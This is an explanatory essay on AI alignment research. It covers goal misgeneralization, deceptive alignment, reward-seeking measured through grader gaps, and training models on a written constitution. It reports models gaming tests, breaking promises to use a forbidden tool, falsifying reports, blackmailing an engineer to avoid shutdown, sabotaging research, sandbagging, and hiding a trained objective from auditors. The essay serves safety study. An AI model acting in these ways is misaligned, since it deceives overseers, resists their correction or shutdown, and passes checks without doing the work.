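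Proxies are often easier to learn. In a game where opening chests earned points and each chest used up a key, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because keys turned up more often than rewards did. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about human evolution. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than a built-in dislike of pain.

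More recent evidence shows that how a network generalizes can depend heavily on what it contains before the final stage of training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements didn't include coordinates. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their data, and their final errors in this stage were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then trained every model on a new task about angles between cities, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Most models learned this well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions of the same kind. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

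To test the cause, they pulled the internal representations of two poor models toward those of a good one, and accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. The experiment concerns skill rather than goals, since a model that gets an angle wrong isn't competently pursuing something else. But it isolates the mechanism that the fourth step relies on. Models with identical training and a similar fit to the training questions behaved very differently on other questions because their networks had represented different things beforehand.

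Some evidence concerns values more directly. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on data expressing some values changes behavior that expresses others. It cites findings that training language models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them sycophantic and much more error-prone, and that training on a variety of beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. These side effects fit the argument, but they are weaker evidence than CoinRun because warm, empathetic training answers may themselves contain some flattery.

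### Learned optimizers and inner alignment

So far, "goal" has meant a pattern in behavior. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens if training produces a network with an internal goal. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

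A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches for parameters that earn a high score. If the network it finds also runs a search of its own, there are two optimizers, each with an objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. Assuming that the network computes the best policy for its own objective, they write the relationship as

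$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \text{where}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

$O_{\text{base}}$ is the objective that training uses, such as expected reward, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the objective that the network uses to choose its policy. The training algorithm scores only the resulting policy $\pi_\theta$ and never compares $O_{\text{mesa}}$ with $O_{\text{base}}$, so a network can score well with any $O_{\text{mesa}}$ that leads to good behavior in training. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two objectives match inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of making $O_{\text{base}}$ match what the developers want, and a perfect reward model would solve only outer alignment.

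One example is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor, so the robot earns excellent scores. In a home with potted plants, it finds that the soil is a richer source. A robot that had only a habit of vacuuming floors would leave the plants alone. A mismatch between the robot's objective and the intended one is more dangerous because the robot can find new ways to achieve its objective.

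An internal objective also creates a problem that broader training might not fix. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching corner A of a grid but wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training covers the first two episodes, and any visit to B during training changes the agent so that it goes to A from then on. An agent that knows all this can reach B three times by going to A until training ends, but only once by going straight to B. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The agent must have an objective that extends beyond a single update, understand what training selects for, and expect training to end. Such an agent would behave correctly whenever it recognized that it was in training, so its objective could not be inferred from its good scores.

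The coin experiment doesn't demonstrate any of this. Langosco and colleagues stress that goals can misgeneralize in a network that does no internal search, and that their work doesn't address learned optimizers. The four-step argument doesn't depend on learned optimizers either, and applies to a policy made up of habits as well as to one that plans.

### Reward as reinforcement

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in policy-gradient training only determines how strongly an update reinforces whatever produced the behavior. Turner thought people tend to misread reward as a statement of how good each outcome is, which a sufficiently clever agent will learn to maximize. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern trash, bins and how to move an arm, so the update strengthens those. If the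 robot later learns that the button exists, the robot has no reason to seize the button, because thoughts about it have never led to reward.

Turner counts an agent as optimizing for reward only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A person who would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza meets this definition, but one who wants the actual pizza doesn't. Turner thinks training may produce such an agent, but that nobody should assume it will by default. Few people worry that a robot that always works in a blue room will learn to put trash away in order to see blue walls, though that is also possible in principle.

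Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies high reward, such as clean floors. Turner adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it. This is the underdetermination argument again, with "pursue the reward itself" as one more goal that fits the training data. A defender of the 2019 paper replied that the paper had already made Turner's basic point, and that the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether to call a reward function an "objective". The practical difference is in emphasis. Turner advises developers to spend less effort on finding a reward that would be safe to maximize and more on working out which computations each reward strengthens.

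The claim is narrower than many retellings suggest. Turner limited it to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, so it doesn't cover planners that score plans with a learned value function. In 2025 Turner also conceded having overlooked that language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can already be present for RLHF to strengthen. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do come to track their graders.

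### More gaming after training on honest answers

If updates strengthen the thinking behind an answer, training on correct answers that come from bad thinking should have bad effects. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this on coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case, which is a form of specification gaming.

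The researchers first told the language model GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and 28% of its answers gamed the tests. They sampled up to ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. Another language model filtered out the gamed answers, and the researchers then removed by hand two or three that it had missed, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction that had encouraged gaming and trained the model to produce the honest answers without it.

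The resulting model gamed the tests significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained only on gamed answers with the instruction left in. Training on honest answers with the instruction left in reduced gaming. The researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Gaming rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed often to begin with, but every model gamed more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

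The most likely explanation, which Azarbal and colleagues also favor, is that the training text included the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model mentioned the tests in half of these passages, wrote that it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. It considered gaming the tests, decided against it, and wrote an honest program. Training then reinforced this reasoning about gaming along with the program, but without the instruction that had prompted the reasoning.

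It is also the main objection to calling the labels perfect, because they were perfect only for the final programs. A judge that also scored the reasoning would have rejected some of the examples. The result therefore shows that an accurate judgment of outcomes can teach gaming when the update acts on more than the outcome, but not that a fully accurate reward can. Even the link to Turner's theory is loose, because the model was directly trained to write out the reasoning, and reinforcing written words is less surprising than reinforcing hidden computations. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate the two effects, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test.

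A comment on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* points out that the researchers filtered out gamed answers in training but not in the evaluation, although the problems for both came from the same source. The effect appeared in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers think it is almost certainly not why leading models game tests. Ordinary training without a loophole can turn out well. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model gamed its evaluation about 79% of the time after reinforcement learning with an exploitable flaw in the grading, and about 0% of the time after the same kind of training without the flaw.

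### When training does favor the pursuit of reward

The writer Gwern objects to Turner that a policy-gradient method can itself build a policy that pursues reward. An example is a machine with two levers, only one of which gives reward at any time, where the rewarded lever switches from time to time. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the rewarded lever and keeps pulling it after a switch, until further training slowly changes its parameters. A network that receives its recent rewards as input and can remember them learns to change levers after a few unrewarded pulls, perhaps five, even with its parameters frozen. Training has produced a policy that finds the reward and pursues it. A training algorithm that does no planning can therefore still produce a policy that plans.

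The objection is correct, and it rules out any general claim that policy-gradient training can't produce reward-maximizers. But giving a policy its rewards as input isn't enough to make it pursue reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and could observe its past rewards. In training it sometimes had a partner that always knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed it anyway, despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. A policy that ignores the reward input in the lever game earns less reward during training, whereas following the partner in the sphere game had always worked, so the agent had never needed to check the partner against the rewards.

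Other critics of Turner argue that training will favor the pursuit of reward, because a policy that understands its situation will score higher by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by simply doing the task. They are right if the reward sometimes differs from success at the task. If a grader occasionally rewards a wrong answer that looks right, a policy that tries to satisfy the grader scores higher than one that tries to answer correctly, so training favors the first policy. If the reward is perfectly accurate, the two policies score the same, and which one training produces again depends on the network. Errors in the reward can therefore reinforce particular bad answers and also favor policies that pursue reward over policies that do the task. The objection is stronger the more often real graders are wrong, and few are close to perfect.

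Another reply is that the training process as a whole searches for high reward even if no individual policy does, because researchers compare algorithms, adjust settings and discard runs that score badly. This is a good reason to expect trained policies to be competent at what developers measure, but a weaker reason to expect them to have the intended goal. Researchers can't distinguish two policies that score the same unless they choose tests on which the scores differ. For example, a developer who scores finished CoinRun agents only on levels with the coin at the end will keep an agent that just runs right. If the developer moves the coin in a few test levels, that agent will score worse and be discarded.

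## Whether trained models come to pursue the grader's approval

Language models are trained on text about graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so they could learn to pursue the grader's approval directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model or a set of tests in training, an evaluation afterwards, or a monitor that watches the deployed model. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for an odd number, but a block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

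Specification gaming is a kind of behavior, whereas reward-seeking is one possible reason for it. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent with no concept of a grader learned to drive its boat in loops, hitting targets for points. A language model could likewise learn to skip every difficult test out of habit. Conversely, a reward-seeker with a good grader may never game its specification. Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the maximum. A reward-seeker might do this if it could, but it might just write whatever the grader scores highly, so removing the incentive to tamper would not by itself prevent reward-seeking.

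A terminal reward-seeker pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one pursues it as a means to something else, such as keeping its goals or gaining influence later. The deceptively aligned agent that visits corner A until training ends is an instrumental reward-seeker. The two types behave alike while the grader has power over them, but once the grader loses that power, the instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to keep seeking its approval.

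Both also behave like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the right thing, which is the underdetermination problem again. If the grader rewards honest reports, a model that values honesty and one that values approval will write the same reports. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the model believes the grader rewards.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change that belief would be to describe the grader in the prompt, but capable models may treat such a description as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Reading a model's written reasoning isn't enough either, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

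Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, therefore used synthetic document finetuning. They trained models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks describing a world in which some claim is true. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could then have imitated that AI.

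Teaching a model one belief about what the grader rewards is not enough to show whether it pursues the grader's approval. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and starts to write them, it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law preferred comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions.

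The researchers therefore finetuned two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

$R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, in this case comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. To average over several features, the researchers used differences in log-odds, so that a rise from 95% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%.

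They applied this to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap rose during training in all three pairings that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on two other main tests.

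### Promises that depend on the grader

The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and a supervisor will grant access only if the model promises never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and then broke it.

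| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises at close to this 87% rate before finetuning, so the documents did not teach it to break them. Its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, after which it mostly kept its promises. This is hard to explain if the model simply wants to finish its tasks, because it then left most of them unfinished even though the leadership wanted them done. The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after finetuning than before, whichever belief about the grader it was taught. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made promises more prominent to the model, regardless of what the grader rewarded.

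In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

Training that rewards cheating also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on short Python problems. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the change suggests a broader tendency to follow the grader.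 The smaller effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less strongly.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version had its largest gaps in favor of the party it was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean toward the grader. The method therefore seems better at detecting changes in a model than at ranking which parties it most tries to please.

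The gap could also rise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, which would make a small constant preference for the grader look larger. The flat results for users against leadership don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between the two would show no gap however well it learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounts for the rise.

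Finetuning can also change more than the intended belief. When Apollo's researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would remove its abilities if it scored high on a test, the model sometimes reasoned that they had already removed them, and deliberately did badly. The main study did not compare models before and after finetuning on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so it can't rule out such side effects. It also covers only one o3 training run and mostly short tasks, and its results come from checkpoints without safety training rather than the o3 that OpenAI released.

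The study also does not separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, since both would produce a grader gap. Separating them would require a different pair of beliefs, for example that graders can affect something the model wants in the long run, and that they cannot.

### Turner's case against reward optimization

By 2025, language models gamed tests so often that many people took Turner's 2022 argument that reward is not the optimization target to be wrong. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner (2025) replies that they had confused specification gaming with reward optimization. A model that games a specification finds an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, whereas a reward optimizer pursues the reward signal itself. Turner considers nearly all the reward hacking observed so far to be specification gaming.

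The main evidence is an earlier Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers gradually nudged the language model Claude toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%, which is good evidence that the models tested had little inclination to tamper. But a model can choose actions to get reward without modifying the reward function, and Turner acknowledged that no experiment had yet tested for that. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

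Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward optimization more likely, for three reasons. Models may have picked up the stereotype that smart AIs pursue reward and may act it out. Models have proved easy to steer toward a chosen priority, so a developer who wanted one to prioritize reward could probably make it do so. And, as Turner conceded, models already know about reward when reinforcement learning starts. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and sets out two predictions that published results could refute.

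The first fails if standard reinforcement learning produces a model that tries to influence the reward signal itself and, when it has to choose between more reward and completing the task, takes the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. The second fails only if the first does and there is also evidence that stereotypes about AI were not the cause, such as the same result in a model that never read about AI.

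The results from 2026 don't meet these criteria. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs, but it did this to complete the task and did not tamper with the grader. Redwood's models edited the tests that graded them, which arguably influences the reward signal, but Højmark and colleagues tested them only on coding and never offered them reward without task completion. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models in four environments with built-in loopholes learned tricks that included manipulating an exposed score field. These tricks carried over to other settings only in limited ways, so they don't meet Turner's requirement of diverse tasks.

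Turner's predictions could therefore hold while models become strongly reward-seeking, because the criteria count only attempts to influence the signal. A model that lies whenever it expects the grader to reward lying would not meet the criteria, though its developers would still object to its behavior. One reader takes a middle position in a comment on Turner's essay, saying that o3 aims to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what graders reward than to what people intend, but would not short-circuit its own reward. The promise experiment suggests somewhat stronger reward-seeking than this, since the late checkpoint mostly gave up on the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty.

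### A model built to please reward models

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide this, then had four teams try to discover its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that end with movie recommendations. They then used DPO to train it to exploit all but five of these biases.

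The model also came to exploit the biases held out of DPO training. It had been trained on text saying that reward models score the behaviors in question highly, but DPO had never rewarded it for them, so it had learned something closer to a general rule of doing what reward models score highly than a list of separate habits. The exploitation generalized less well when the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers.

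A final stage trained the model to deny its objective. Before this stage, an automated interrogator could get it to confess. Afterwards, it confessed in almost no conversations, even when the interrogator knew about the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues did find a pattern of internal activity that appeared both when the model exploited different biases and when it read the documents describing them. But in the original Llama, the same pattern appeared mostly in response to technical text, such as chemistry, so an auditor might not have recognized what it meant.

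The experiment shows that a language model can acquire a general goal of pleasing reward models and conceal it. Because the researchers set out to create that goal, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

### Models that reason about their own training

Instrumental reward-seeking requires a model to consider how training will change it. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman found such reasoning while reviewing standard tests of GLM-5.3, another language model (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). The model sometimes reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do, although the tests didn't mention training or future models.

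In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, terminal reward-seeking can lead to the instrumental form. They infer this from reading many transcripts, and no experiment has yet tested it on this model.

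### Why more reward may not correct a reward-seeker

Developers could fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin during training, because an agent that ran past the coin then lost reward. The same approach may not work on a reward-seeker. Every new training situation has a grader, and a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will approve gets full reward, so training never penalizes its motive. If it guesses wrong, training may only correct its belief about the grader.

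Suppose developers catch a coding assistant claiming that tests passed when they hadn't, and start penalizing false claims in coding tasks. The assistant might come to care about honesty, or it might learn that graders of coding tasks now check for honesty. Its scores would be perfect either way. If it were then given bookkeeping tasks, where it expected no such check, it would stay honest only in the first case.

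Some evidence suggests that reasoning about graders can survive training meant to align a model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) measures how often o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of its scenario. In a test with an impossible coding task, this reasoning appeared in 62.1% of runs at the end of capabilities training and in 58.3% of runs of the released model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, the reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. The persistence of this reasoning in the coding task is only indirect evidence of reward-seeking, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it.

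Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, may help keep the model from learning to follow the grader against their wishes. Azarbal and colleagues' model gamed tests less when the instruction that encouraged gaming stayed in its training data. Højmark and colleagues consider the technique a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

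Developers could also select against models that visibly seek reward, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this may favor models that are harder to detect. Reward-seekers belong to a broader family of models that pursue whatever makes training keep a behavior. Another member, the influence-seeker, wants to shape how the deployed AI behaves and will give up reward to do so. To tell the two apart, developers might truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. A pure reward-seeker that trusted the offer would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence-seeker would decline because it would expect developers not to deploy a model that accepted.

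If developers then train against models that accept such offers, they may end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that no longer believes the offers. This argument concerns idealized motives, and Redwood Research expects real models to have mixed ones. Redwood also points out an advantage of reward-seekers. A reward-seeker that monitors another copy of itself has little reason to hide that copy's misbehavior, since reporting it earns reward. Developers could keep the test out of training, but other changes to training could still favor models that avoid notice. Developers would therefore need to find out why a change improved the test results before trusting the improvement.

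## Knowing what people value and being moved by it

A language model learns a great deal about human values during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, much of it about what people want, resent and regret. Reward models built from language models draw on the same knowledge. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the policy may already contain a good model of human values of its own. It can explain, for example, why nobody should run a noisy dishwasher beside a sleeping baby. Whether that knowledge influences what it does when it runs the kitchen is a separate question, which people were debating years before language models could give such explanations.

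### The genie that knows but doesn't care

A common objection to worries about AI is that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant, so they need only tell it to do what they mean. On this view, a machine that confused "make people happy" with putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too stupid to be dangerous.

Rob Bensinger, who came to represent the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, answered this objection in 2013. He argued that programmers must write an AI's objective before either they or the AI understand human values well. The AI may later improve itself until it understands exactly what they meant, but by then it is pursuing the objective they wrote, and understanding their intentions gives it no reason to switch. The programmers could add an instruction telling the AI to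 adopt the right values once it can recognize them, but they would have to write that instruction in code too, and any mistake in it would remain after the AI improved itself.

MIRI's technical agenda makes the same point with an analogy. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraception abhorrent. Understanding the process that shaped them does not change what they desire.

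The slogan for this view is "the genie knows but doesn't care." Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers wrote, and is indifferent only to what they meant by it. The genie is an agent with an explicit but badly written objective, not one that ignores its orders, as the slogan can suggest. A language model has no hand-written utility function, so only part of the argument applies to it, namely that a system can represent a value accurately without that value controlling what it does.

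### What language models changed

Barnett argued that language models should nevertheless make MIRI more optimistic, because they had eased the second of two difficulties MIRI had described. The first is getting an AI to adopt the objective its makers give it. The second, the value identification problem, is producing an objective worth adopting, meaning a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and that people can use. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't solve the second problem, since it might lie about them or stay silent.

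Soares illustrated the second problem in 2017 with the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its only order is to fill a cauldron. GPT-4, the leading model when Barnett wrote, generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. When someone described an outcome and asked GPT-4 whether it was good, its judgment was close to an average person's. Barnett proposed that developers could query a later model the same way and use its answers as a "human value function", but did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values.

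Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have only weak control over what an AI prefers, which makes complicated preferences harder to instill than simple ones. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim explicitly disclaimed in the post.

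The two sides agreed, then, about what a superintelligence would know, but disagreed about how much it helps to have that knowledge early and in a usable form. Barnett approved one commenter's summary of his position, which was that a program can now just call GPT and ask it what is good, so the target takes very few bits to specify. A critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought this unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and would lack context, while a language model inside an agent could share its whole train of thought. They are right that the built-in model would give better advice, but neither arrangement makes the agent follow it, which was the critic's stronger point.

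Another commenter suggested measuring how complicated a goal is for a system that already has a good model of the world. This can be written $K(g\mid M)$, the number of bits needed to specify goal $g$ given world model $M$. To illustrate with invented numbers (nobody has measured the real ones), suppose it takes 100,000 bits to describe a family's wishes from scratch, but only 20 to point to the concept "what this family wants" inside a language model. Pointing to "what the grader will score highly" in the same model might take 18. If training tends to find simpler goals first, it will find the goal of scoring well before the goal of doing what the family wants. Pretraining therefore makes the intended goal much easier to reach, but it does the same for some competing goals.

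Barnett's case is strongest on timing. Bensinger assumed that an AI would get its objective first and its understanding later, but a language model has the relevant concepts before developers begin shaping its behavior. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's conceding that neither of them had expected AI to become so good with language so early. Yudkowsky still saw little hope in this. He would most want an AI to value ideas such as accepting correction and having a low impact on the world, and he did not expect a model to learn these from human text because people don't live by them. A commenter replied that people do write about those ideas.

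The disagreement about motivation was harder to settle. One commenter asked what evidence from inside GPT-4 could show that it merely predicted human preferences and did not have them, and the thread produced no test that would answer this. Vojta Kovarik said instead that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the difficulty is making powerful models care robustly, which means having no competing concerns, generalizing correctly, and holding up under much more optimization. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), likewise considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Researchers can at least study robustness experimentally, by training a model in one kind of situation and testing it in another.

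### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic tries to connect a model's knowledge of values to its actions by writing down the intended values and training the model on them. Its constitution for Claude, a 20,000-word document, plays a direct role in both supervised training and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). The document contains only seven absolute prohibitions, by Lawfare's count, and at least fourteen values for Claude to weigh against one another.

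In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of teaching these values. They started from a failure in Claude 4. In one fictional scenario, an AI with access to company email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Two similar scenarios tempt the AI to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three scenarios.

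The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. For a second set, they added instructions to the prompt, such as to work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. The AI also resisted in these transcripts, but was more likely to discuss its values and explain why it was declining. In a third set, the user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution.

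| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (words or parts of words) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, AI resists and discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter, because the AI behaves well in both sets of transcripts. The amount of data doesn't explain the drop, since several of the comparisons came out much the same with exactly 8,000 transcripts per set. The result also fits Azarbal and colleagues' coding experiment, in which training on honest answers that included reasoning about gaming tests increased gaming. In both experiments, training seems to have strengthened the reasoning in the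 text as well as the behavior.

The advice result is more surprising, because the model learned from other people's dilemmas and then behaved better in its own. But the advice format did little by itself. To make the data, Claude drafted an answer, reviewed it against the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers skipped this rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

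The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behavior, ahead of both models trained on test-like dilemmas. This result matters more than the low scores in the table, because training on something close to a test can lower the score without fixing the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled ones.

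### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 failed because nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar role, they argue, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

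If the expectation comes from training text, more training text might change it. The researchers further trained a model that had only been pretrained, using documents and fictional stories written by language models. The documents discussed the constitution and AIs that live up to it. The stories showed AIs behaving well and narrated their thinking, including how they handled criticism or set boundaries in a difficult conversation. None of the stories were about blackmail. After ordinary chat training as a last step, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but the researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

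A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled it better also gave more fitting answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. They infer that the models had partly absorbed the content. But the models were trained on different documents and in different amounts, and more training on them could improve recall and behavior separately. The benefits also lasted, which is stronger evidence. When the researchers gave several versions of a smaller Claude model further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the versions trained on the documents kept their lead.

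### How far the effects reach

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging account from within Anthropic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

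The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the most direct kind of training generalizes poorly, and their better methods lowered average rates on a limited set of tests. They say they can't rule out other situations in which Claude would act harmfully. Still, Lindsey's assessment is a reason to read the drop from 22% to 1% as a result about those scenarios and similar ones, rather than as a measure of how well Claude has taken on the constitution.

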